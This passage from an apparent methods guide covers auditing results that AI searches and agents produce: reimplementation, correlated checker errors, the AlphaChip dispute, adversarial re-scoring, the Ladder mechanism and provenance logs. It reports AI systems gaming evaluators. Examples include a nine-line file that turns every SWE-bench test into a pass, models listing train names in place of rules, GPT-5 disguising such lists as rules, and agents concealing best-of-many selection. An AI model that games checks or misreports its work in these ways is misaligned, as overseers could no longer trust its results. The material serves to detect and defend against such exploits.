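| Reruns the authors' code | Misreported figures, missing files, a lucky run | Most exploits, because the same evaluator accepts them again |
| Runs the code on new inputs | Memorized answers, and shortcuts that work only on the original tests | Mistakes that the evaluator makes on every input |
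| Rebuilds the checker from the problem statement | Bugs, loose tolerances and missing checks in the original evaluator | A misreading of the statement that both checkers share |
| Rebuilds the whole method from the paper | Hand-tuning, special data and other conditions that the paper left out | Mistakes that are part of the description |

How much to reimplement depends on the claim. Verifying a circle packing requires only a new checker. Verifying that one search method beats another requires someone to run or rebuild the method on problems its developers didn't choose. Fields use "reproduce" and "replicate" in conflicting ways, so an audit should state which parts it reran and which it rebuilt.

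A failed reimplementation is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the independent team may have made a mistake. Suppose a careful team succeeds 70% of the time if a claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A reader who thought the claim 80% likely should raise that to 98% after a success, but lower it only to 56% after a failure.

### Errors in common

Suppose three checks each catch 70% of exploits. If they fail independently, an exploit has a 0.3³ = 2.7% chance of getting past all three, so together they catch 97.3%. If the third check copies the first, it adds nothing, and together they catch 1 − 0.3² = 91%.

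Checks can also fail together when nobody has copied anything. Suppose half of all exploits are easy to find, and each check catches 95% of them. The other half are subtle, and each check catches 45% of those. Each check still catches 70% on average, but all three miss 0.55³, or about 17%, of the subtle exploits. Together they catch 91.7% of all exploits, barely more than when one check is a copy.

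Some safety-critical systems run several separately written programs and let them vote, on the assumption that they will rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program they trusted.

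Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). One Irvine program failed on only 97 inputs, and a Virginia program failed on 94 of those. The Virginia program failed on 0.23% of all inputs, so the expected overlap by chance was less than one input.

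Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but not with limited precision. More than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They stressed that they had studied only one fairly small program, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless.

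*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding agents, using 23 models in total, wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs came from different agents.

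Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points, when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (−1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (1, 0), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05.

A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three programs reduced that to 131. However, much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for single programs would have been 173. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the programs share. A few failures also came from an ambiguity in the specification, which some agents resolved differently from the reference program. So when two checkers disagree, the problem statement may be at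 fault.

Language models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model judging less accurate models overrated them, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

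Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the standard formula, ten such judges are worth

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five.

The problem is worse if one language model writes both the result and its checker. A model that confuses the two circles will write a program that finds the wrong circle and a checker that confirms it. The program and checker will agree on every input, so more tests won't reveal the mistake. A checker from a different company's model is better, but Ron and colleagues' results suggest that it may well contain the same mistake. It is safer to check the answer by a different method. For the circles, a slow program could try thousands of possible centers and measure the distance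 from each to the farthest point, which doesn't require a formula for the circle. A person can also work out a few cases by hand, preferably unusual ones such as three points almost in a line.

### The dispute over chip placement

Rebuilding a whole method is harder, as the argument over Google's AlphaChip shows. AlphaChip decides where to place a chip's macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays. A neural network puts them on a grid one at a time, and a conventional program then arranges the much smaller cells around them. The evaluator computes a "proxy cost", which is the estimated wire length plus half the density and half the congestion. The chip's actual speed and power use are known only after commercial software has placed and wired everything, which takes too long for every candidate.

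In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the method took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". It also beat RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements. Apart from an open-source processor called Ariane, the test cases were parts of Google's own AI chips, which outsiders could not obtain.

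A group inside Google claimed in 2022 that a well-implemented version of simulated annealing did better. Google declined to publish the group's study. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, made the first outside attempt to reimplement the system, and had to reverse-engineer two parts that Google had released only in compiled form. They concluded that human experts and simulated annealing outperformed the system. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, then compared the *Nature* paper with the two critical studies in a 2024 review in *Communications of the ACM*.

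Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego team had not run the method as published. Their main complaint was that the team had skipped pre-training, in which the network practices on other chip blocks first. They compared this to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. In their own tests on Ariane, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one reached in six.

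The San Diego team answered most of the objections in a much larger study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, whose latest version dates from late 2025.

| Google's objection | First attempt | Updated study |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | None | Google's released pre-trained model, and models that the team pre-trained itself |
| Too few processes collecting training data (*Nature*: 512) | 26 | 256 |
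| Too few graphics processors (*Nature*: 16) | 8 | 8 |
| Training stopped too early | 200 rounds | 400 rounds, with restarts after failures |
| Outdated chip technology | 45 and 12 nanometers | 7 nanometers added |

The San Diego team checked its rebuild on Google's public version of Ariane. The pre-trained AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's own published run, which is good evidence that the team was using the software correctly. Simulated annealing reached 0.750, with an estimated wire length 14% shorter than AlphaChip's. It ran for 11 hours without graphics processors, compared with 55 hours for AlphaChip.

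The other comparisons covered three chip designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing had the lower proxy cost in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven. The paper reports that AlphaChip had better timing in six, but the paper's results table shows only five. On the two larger designs, human experts produced better layouts than AlphaChip in five of six cases. For one of these designs, AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing as simulated annealing.

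The update also supports Google on two points. On a design with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed completely without pre-training but succeeded with it, so leaving out pre-training could have made a large difference. Simulated annealing still did slightly better on that design, in 10 hours compared with AlphaChip's 189. The San Diego team had reported in 2023 that AlphaChip's wires were up to 10% shorter when it received an initial layout from commercial software. The update did not find this advantage again, which is consistent with a test by Goldie and colleagues.

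The effect of the difference in computing power is harder to determine. Both sides cite the same 2022 paper by Google researchers. Goldie and colleagues use it to argue that more graphics processors lead to better layouts, but the largest setup in the experiment they cite had eight, the same number the San Diego team used. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 16 would have helped.

Google's strongest evidence is that its engineers used AlphaChip's layouts in real products, with 10 in one generation of its AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. This shows that the layouts were good enough for very expensive chips, but not that a simpler method would have done worse. Google bases its claim of superhuman layouts on internal comparisons. In a blind study of 20 chip blocks, its engineers preferred AlphaChip to one commercial program by 13 to 4 and to another by 15 to 1, with the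 rest tied. The design is good, but nobody outside Google can repeat the study because the chip blocks are secret and the vendors' licenses prohibit public comparisons. A second team rebuilt the method with independent code and got the published results, but that team was also at Google.

The San Diego results show that a good conventional method usually does better on the public designs, with much less computation. They don't show that Google's figures for its own chips were wrong. Markov alleged cherry-picking and misreporting. According to Goldie and colleagues, he offered no evidence for this and did not disclose that he had co-authored the internal Google study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum in September 2024 instead of a correction. Goldie and colleagues quote one of its editors as writing that "there is little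 that actually needs correcting". The journal's review is relevant to the allegations, but it did not retest the method.

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outside group that had published a reproduction of the *Nature* claims. *DiversePlace* (2026), a paper on a newer placement method, grouped AlphaChip with early methods that were slow and often scaled poorly, but it did not test this. The public evidence favors the critics on whether AlphaChip beats good conventional methods. No one outside Google has confirmed the company's results on its own chips.

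Both sides may also have been optimizing the wrong quantity. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their rankings by wire length and timing after full wiring. The correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.05 and 0.09 for two measures of timing. All 30 layouts had fairly low proxy costs, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, but a method that achieves a better proxy cost still may not produce a faster chip.

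### Weak baselines and replication rates

An auditor can rebuild a new method, confirm everything the paper reports about it, and still miss that the comparison was unfair. In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed machine-learning methods for solving the equations of fluids. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, such as a standard method running at needlessly high precision. An auditor therefore has to rebuild the baseline too, and tune it as carefully as the new method. This can take several attempts. For example, the San Diego team's new version of simulated annealing used a quarter as many processors as the team's 2023 version and lowered the proxy cost by up to 26%.

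Rerunning the code also won't reveal data leakage, which occurs when information about the test answers gets into the training data. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan listed 294 affected papers in 17 fields. They collected papers in which other researchers had already found leakage, so the count isn't an error rate. When they corrected several studies that predicted civil wars, the complex models no longer did substantially better than decades-old statistical methods.

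The best-known replication rate comes from psychology, where the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies with new participants in 2015. Of the original studies, 97% reported a statistically significant effect, compared with 36% of the replications, and the effects in the replications were about half as large on average. In 2025 a Brazilian project reported that between 15% and 45% of 47 biomedical experiments replicated, depending on the criterion.

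None of these figures measures evaluator exploitation, but journals have long favored significant results, much as a search selects for high scores, and the smaller effects in the psychology replications are consistent with the winner's curse. The figures also suggest that a starting probability of 80% is too high in some fields. Under the earlier assumptions about rebuilding, a claim that starts at 40% would rise to 90% after a successful rebuild or fall to 17% after a failed one.

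### The elliptic-curve seeds

Some AI findings are far easier to rebuild. Many digital signatures rely on a set of elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Each curve comes from a "seed", a number that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation, which raised suspicions of a hidden weakness. In 2023, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a reward for finding the seeds' origin. Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, was rumored to have made them by scrambling English sentences with a hash function. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that the message was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

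*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning this theory. In under half an hour, Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes checking this with his own program, written in Go. The program starts drand48 with the time in seconds since 1970 and generates bytes one at a time. It tries each group of 20 bytes as a seed and rejects those that don't give a valid curve. Given the time 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, it reaches the published seed of the curve P-256 on the 1,842nd try. Other times in 1997 and 1998 lead to the seeds of the other curves.

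A coincidence is practically impossible. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶, so trying 8,192 (2¹³) seeds for each second would produce about 2³⁹ numbers. A seed has 160 bits, so the chance that an unrelated seed would be among those numbers is about 2³⁹ / 2¹⁶⁰, or 1 in 2¹²¹. Shared errors aren't a concern either, because if Claude and Valsorda had misunderstood the procedure in the same way, their programs would have agreed with each other but not with numbers that had been in print since 2000.

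The procedure gives 21 acceptable seeds for the prime-field curves that Valsorda examined, but only 10 were published, and he could not find a rule that excludes the other 11. He took this unexplained selection into account when he considered whether the NSA could have chosen the seeds to create a weakness. Even if the NSA had been free to pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had about 2³⁰ options, while the best-known proposal for hiding a weakness in the seeds would have needed 2⁷⁰.

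## Adversarial re-scoring

Valsorda could compare his program's output with the published seeds, but few results have such a fixed target. An auditor can check the others by adversarial re-scoring, which means scoring the finished result again with evaluators built to expose exploits and kept out of the search.

The auditor first freezes the result by saving the exact program, coordinates or data and publishing a hash of the files (a short code that changes if anyone edits them). The auditor then writes the new evaluators and records what a genuine result should score on each before running them to see whether the score collapses. Freezing matters because a frozen exploit gets past a new evaluator only if that evaluator has the same gap as the old one, whereas a search that can revise its result after each failure may find other gaps.

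### Tests that try to break a result

The simplest test uses new inputs, but they must differ from the old ones in ways that matter. FunSearch, for instance, also evolved a rule for online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and a program must pack them into as few bins as possible. The search used five problem instances, and its rule beat the best hand-designed ones on other instances from the same benchmark and from three related datasets. But the item sizes in all these instances came from the same distribution. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) therefore re-scored five rules written by language models on a much wider range of datasets. Many such rules overfit and did poorly outside narrow clusters of instances, according to a summary in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025).

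*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) measured the same effect by letting some searches read the evaluator's source code, including its fixed test cases, while they wrote signal-processing programs. This raised the score by an average of 0.093 on the original test, but the advantage shrank to 0.009 on new kinds of signal and noise. For circle packing, reading the evaluator changed the score by less than 1%, since the evaluator scores the one arrangement the problem asks for and has no test cases to memorize.

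If the official tests for a task are public, the auditor can alter them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, does this with tests for the Ethereum blockchain. It changes account balances and limits on computation, so an agent that has memorized the published answers fails the altered tests.

Another test changes the input in a way that should leave a real answer valid. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The evaluator checked only whether the answer gave each train the right direction, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The team then renamed every train and car, kept the colors, and scored the same answers again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list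 fails because it uses the old names.

GPT-5 mini submitted no such lists at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 lists came from the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5 sometimes disguised its list as a rule ("a train goes east if it has car 0_1, or car 1_1…"), which renaming also exposes. The study covered only this type of puzzle. Renaming can't expose a wrong rule that happens to fit the examples. If the only eastbound train has a red car and the only westbound one has a blue car, "has a red car" and "has no blue car" both pass after renaming, and the auditor needs a train with a green car to tell them apart.

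The choice of transformation matters too. The ReLU program that returned its input unchanged would pass a test that doubles the input, because its output would correctly double. But it would fail a test of the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x for any nonzero x, because it would give x − (−x) = 2x. The auditor can run this test without knowing the right output for either input.

Stricter tolerances can expose results like AlphaEvolve's crowded polygon, whose points are a millionth apart. It would pass with a tolerance of 10⁻¹² and fail with 10⁻¹³. A genuine solution with rounded coordinates might also fail, so the auditor should refine a copy of the result using more digits. If there is an exact solution nearby, the mismatch can shrink toward zero while the points stay well apart. In the crowded polygon, the points would have to move even closer together for the mismatch to shrink.

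The auditor can also remove a part that should be necessary and score the result again. If the result is genuine, its score should fall sharply. SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real software, runs its tests in the same environment that the agent's changes go into. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-line file that the testing tool loads automatically and that changes every reported outcome to a pass. An auditor who deleted the repair but left this file would still see a perfect score. A score that survives the removal suggests an exploit but doesn't prove one, because evolved programs often contain harmless leftovers.

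### Planting flaws to test the audit

An audit may find nothing because it missed the flaws. Someone can measure how good the audit is by planting flaws and counting how many it catches.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested their flawed evaluators before training any models on them. For 60 access requests, a program generated explanations known to be faithful, padded with irrelevant features, or wrong. The team then measured how often each evaluator preferred the worse of two explanations, counting each tie as half an error. The evaluator that looked only at the final decision had an error rate of 50.4%, no better than chance. The one that models later exploited by citing nearly every feature had an error rate of 20.8%, because it couldn't detect padding.

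*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds known flaws to the task itself, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and automatically flags any agent that reads it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the idea to command-line tasks. An auditor could run a search in such an environment, try to identify the exploits without seeing the flags, and then compare their findings with the flags.

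If an audit catches all of 20 planted flaws, we can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of flaws like them, since 0.86²⁰ is about 5%. It will probably catch a smaller share of exploits that nobody thought to plant.

### Why an evaluator wears out

Each score that a search receives reveals a little about the hidden test, so the test becomes less reliable with use. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on machine-learning competitions, where participants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote.

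Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 labels and the attacker makes 1,000 random submissions. The roughly 500 that score above 50% are right on about 50.6% of the labels on average. Their majority vote should be right on about 61%, even though the attacker knows nothing about the subject. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack with 4,000 labels on the leaderboard and 8,000 held back, the final submission scored much better than chance on the leaderboard labels but no better than chance on the held-back ones.

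An evaluator can become unreliable during training even without a deliberate attack. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used a small fine-tuned language model to grade mathematics answers during training. After about 450 training iterations, its grades diverged sharply from those of GPT-4o, the study's independent judge.

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder mechanism, reports a new score only if it beats the best reported score by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. It also rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin. With a margin of one percentage point, six submissions might go like this:

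| Submission | Score on the hidden test | Score reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.7% | 70% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.4% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.2% | 71% |
| 6 | 72.3% | 72% |

Exact scores would reveal that submission 3 did slightly better than submission 2, and the search could build on a difference that may be pure luck. The Ladder gives both the same score. This also makes the attack above fail, because it depends on identifying which of its random submissions did slightly better than chance.

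For k submissions and n test cases, the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3), whereas the attack can create an error proportional to √(k/n) on an ordinary leaderboard. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises the Ladder's limit by about a quarter but multiplies √k by about 32. Halving the Ladder's limit takes eight times as many test cases. Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own margin with a statistical test. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

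The guarantee assumes that all submissions go through one Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Several search runs that share results would presumably cause the same problem. The Ladder protects only against overfitting to the test cases. A candidate that falsely reports a length of one thousand beats any reasonable margin, and the Ladder will report its score.

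### How many results to audit

A search may produce more results than anyone can examine closely, so auditors often check only a sample. Suppose they pick 60 at random and find no exploits. If 5% of all results were exploits, a sample of 60 would contain none with a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The 95% upper limit on the exploit rate is therefore about 5%, which can be quickly estimated as 3/60. A collection of 1,000 results could still contain up to about 50 exploits at that limit. If the auditors find one exploit in the 60, the limit rises to about 8%.

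This calculation assumes that the audit catches every exploit it examines. If tests with planted flaws suggest that it catches only 70% of exploits, the limit after a clean sample is about 5% / 0.7, or 7%.

Small samples easily miss rare exploits. Three of the 120 scheduling runs that Oved and colleagues examined had ended in an exploit. A random sample of 60 would have missed all three 12% of the time. A clean sample is also weak evidence about the highest-scoring result, because the search didn't pick that one at random. Auditors should always examine it separately.

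### Auditing inside the search

An audit can also run during the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, an evolutionary search in which a second AI agent reads every candidate the evaluator has scored. If this agent decides that a candidate exploits the evaluator, that candidate can't become a parent. The team tested Vesper on packing 26 circles, with two runs per setup.

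| Model that wrote the candidates | Second agent | Share flagged | Highest raw score | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | on | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | off | – | over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | on | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | off | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

The scores above ten billion are obviously false, because the circles' total area can't exceed 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. In the runs without the second agent, the team discarded every score above 3, and the best remaining result was as good as the best result with the agent. In another setup, where the agents could consult records of earlier attempts, the second agent flagged 16.6% of the stronger model's candidates, and the best score was lower with checking (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). Ishibashi and colleagues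 conclude that checking helps the stronger model, but these results don't support that. Checking with a second agent uses part of the budget, and on this task one line of arithmetic caught the worst exploits without using any of it. A second agent could be more useful on tasks where false scores look plausible.

The paper reports no error rate for the second agent, which always ran on GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. When this weaker model also wrote the candidates, it was checking its own work, so finding no exploits is weak evidence that there were none. The believable raw scores in the last row are better evidence, at least that the crudest exploits were absent.

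Running a stronger check on every candidate is often impractical. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to use a limited checking budget during reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a model wrote 16 answers to each programming problem and a weak test scored them. Training then reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. A false pass does the most damage when few other answers pass. If it is the only pass among the 16, training reinforces it with a weight of 3.75. The weight falls to 0.97 when eight answers pass and to 0.25 when 15 do.

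The team therefore sent the groups with the fewest passes to the strong check first, until it had checked about a third of all passing answers. Exploits made up about 24% of answers at the start and fell to nearly zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. Under the same limit, checking groups in random order left the rate at 36% to 52%, and checking single answers at random left it at 46% to 56%. When a caught exploit got the same score as an ordinary failure, however, choosing the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than choosing at random. The method also depends on the strong check being reliable. An evolutionary search could use the same idea by saving its most demanding check for candidates about to become parents, though Li and colleagues didn't test that.

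### Auditing the evaluator

Wang, Li and colleagues built BenchJack, which looks for flaws in an evaluator before anyone uses it. A coding agent first maps how the benchmark works and where the evaluator handles data that a candidate controls. It then scans for eight known types of flaw, such as answers stored where the candidate can read them. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the official scoring procedure.

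BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. A working exploit is convincing because anyone can run it and see the score. The 219 flaws are weaker evidence, since many affected only one task and some may not be exploitable on their own.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested an evaluator that checks whether an AI assistant has carried out a user's request. In early training runs, a model learned to fill its messages with complicated, useless code that confused the language model judge. Adding a check on message style stopped this. The team also altered correct sequences of actions, in ways that should either keep them valid or make them invalid, and confirmed that the evaluator gave the right verdicts. Such tests catch only problems that someone anticipated, so the team also labeled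 450 real runs by hand.

| Evaluator | Agreement with human labels | Accepted runs that were correct | Correct runs that it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Gaia2 evaluator | 98% | 99% | 95% |

Both evaluators used the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The Gaia2 evaluator did better because it used ordinary code to check exact details, such as which email the assistant had replied to, and used the language model only to judge flexible ones, such as the wording of a message. The 450 runs came from models working on the benchmark, so the 99% figure may not hold for a model that has trained against the evaluator for a long time.

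*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar precautions in the training of a coding model. An AI judge examined every submission that passed the tests, and any submission confirmed as an exploit got no reward. The developers also looked for nearly identical submissions with different grades, which can reveal a faulty evaluator even if nobody knows which grade is right.

### False alarms and shared blind spots

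Even an accurate auditor produces many false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 results are exploits, and an auditor catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the good results. It will flag 18 exploits and 49 good results, so only about 27% of its alarms are correct. This may be acceptable if a person can look into each alarm, but a search that automatically discards every flagged candidate would discard more good results than exploits.

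AI auditors can also be swayed by rewriting alone. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rewrite 60 conference papers without new experiments. The rewriting cost about $0.25 per paper and raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most changes were stylistic, and the more substantial ones were mostly invented interpretations of the results. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores, so a second AI reviewer is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. The paper also cites false-positive rates of up to 35% for AI tools that look for errors in papers.

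An increase of 0.45 points is modest, and newer models may be harder to fool than the ones in this study (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). In a trial at the 2026 AAAI conference, which Baumann and colleagues describe, participants also preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, though they thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors of their own. The safest way to use an AI auditor is to ask it for a test that anyone can run, such as an input on which the program fails, because persuasive writing can't change the program's output.

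### Whether the problem only moves

Re-scoring may only move the problem from one evaluator to the next, because each new evaluator has gaps of its own. BenchJack's results partly support this. After a second AI agent patched the benchmarks, Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack again and found new exploits. Only four of the patches reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

But almost all the old exploits stopped working on the patched benchmarks. BenchJack succeeded the second time because it could study the new evaluator and write a new exploit for it, which a frozen result can't do. To survive re-scoring, a frozen exploit has to work on several evaluators that played no part in its selection, which could still happen if they all share a mistake.

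Re-scoring with new evaluators loses its advantage if researchers keep submitting results until one passes. Suppose a set of new evaluators wrongly accepts 10% of the exploits that got past the original one. A single frozen exploit has a 10% chance of passing. If the researchers go back to the search after each failure and submit another exploit, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 88%. The new evaluators have then become part of the search, so the auditor needs others that haven't been used in it.

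Repeated patching can also make an evaluator much harder to exploit, if its basic design is sound. On the four benchmarks where patching had worked best, Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair three times. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on two, WebArena and OSWorld. Claude Code both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, so zero means that it found no more exploits. Patches failed mostly on benchmarks where the candidate and the evaluator ran in the same environment. Those benchmarks need a redesign that separates the two.

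## Provenance logs

A provenance log records how a search or an AI agent produced a result. An auditor needs one to learn how many attempts the result took and where its main idea came from, which re-scoring the finished result can't show. The system has to write the log during the work, because nobody can reconstruct ten thousand discarded candidates afterward.

### What to record

A good log lets an outsider trace the winning candidate back to the start of the search and score any candidate again.

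| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Name, exact version and settings of each model | Whether the model changed during the search |
| Every prompt, with any documents that the system retrieved | What the model had in front of it when it proposed an idea |
| The evaluator's code, with its hash in every entry | Whether all the scores come from the same evaluator |
| Random seeds and software versions | Whether a candidate gets the same score again |
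| Every candidate, with its parent and score | Where a jump in the score began |
| Failed and abandoned runs | How many attempts lie behind the best result |
| Human interventions, with times and reasons | What people changed, and which scores they had seen by then |

A seed lets the auditor repeat a program's random choices, but it often doesn't help with a language model on a company's servers, which may answer the same prompt differently even with the same settings. The log therefore has to contain the model's output. Even if the auditor can't regenerate a candidate, they can then run the logged one and compare its score with the score in the log.

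### What an auditor looks for

A chart of the best score over time is a good place to start. In Zhao and colleagues' search for a C compiler, for example, the candidate that only looked up the expected outputs scored far above an earlier, real compiler. An auditor who noticed such a jump could find the candidate responsible and compare it with its parent. Genuine new ideas cause jumps too, so a jump is only a reason to read that candidate first. If the candidate is an exploit, the auditor also has to use the log to find its descendants and rescore them.

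The evaluator's hash shows whether anyone changed the evaluator during the run. Suppose the hash changes after entry 4,000 and the record score is in entry 4,020. The change may be an honest repair, which AlphaEvolve's users often had to make, but scores from before and after it aren't comparable. The auditor should read both versions of the evaluator and rescore the best candidates from both periods with the same version.

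The number of attempts helps the auditor judge how much of the best score may be luck. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study, InnovationEval, in which AI agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after a correction for selection beyond what the task's rules allowed.

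To find the source of an idea, the auditor searches for the first entry that contains it and reads what the model had received by then. If a person had suggested the idea in a prompt, the model didn't discover it. If nothing earlier in the log suggests it, the model may have come up with it or learned it in training, which a log of the search doesn't cover.

### A hash chain with three entries

Someone could edit a log before handing it over. A hash chain makes such edits visible by computing each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the earlier entries.

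Real logs use a hash function such as SHA-256, but a toy function can show the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new score, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. For the first entry, the previous hash is zero.

| Entry | Score | Calculation | Hash (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0 × 31 + 52 = 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 61 | 52 × 31 + 61 = 1,673 | 676 |
| 3 | 97 | 676 × 31 + 97 = 21,053 | 116 |

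The log then protects its entries as follows:

1. At the end of the run, the researchers send the last hash, 116, to an outside timestamping service. The service adds the date and time and signs the result digitally. It never sees the log.
2. Months later, someone deletes entry 2 so that the winner looks like the second attempt. The last hash is now the remainder of 52 × 31 + 97 = 1,709, which is 712.
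3. An auditor recomputes the chain from the remaining entries, gets 712, and finds that the service signed 116.

Without the timestamp, the forger could recompute the whole chain and hand over a consistent log that ends in 712. The forger could also defeat the toy function by changing the last score to 498, which would bring the hash back to 116. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement that gives the same hash.

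If the hashes match, the log entries existed in this form when the timestamping service signed the hash, and nobody has altered them since. The entries may still be false, because a score for an experiment that nobody ran gets a valid hash like any other. Researchers could also run a search ten times, timestamp all ten logs and show only the best one. The chain also doesn't reveal changes made before the timestamp, so a long search should send the service a hash about every hour.

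Other evidence can partly fill these gaps. The evaluator should write the scores itself, to a file that the agent can't change, and the auditor can rerun a random sample of entries. To check that the log is complete, the auditor can compare it with records that someone else keeps. If the log lists 400 runs of five hours on one graphics processor, the cloud provider's bill should show about 2,000 hours, and a bill for 5,000 hours would need an explanation. Researchers can also register each search with an outside party before it starts, which makes it harder to omit one unnoticed.

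### Do logs help auditors find flaws?

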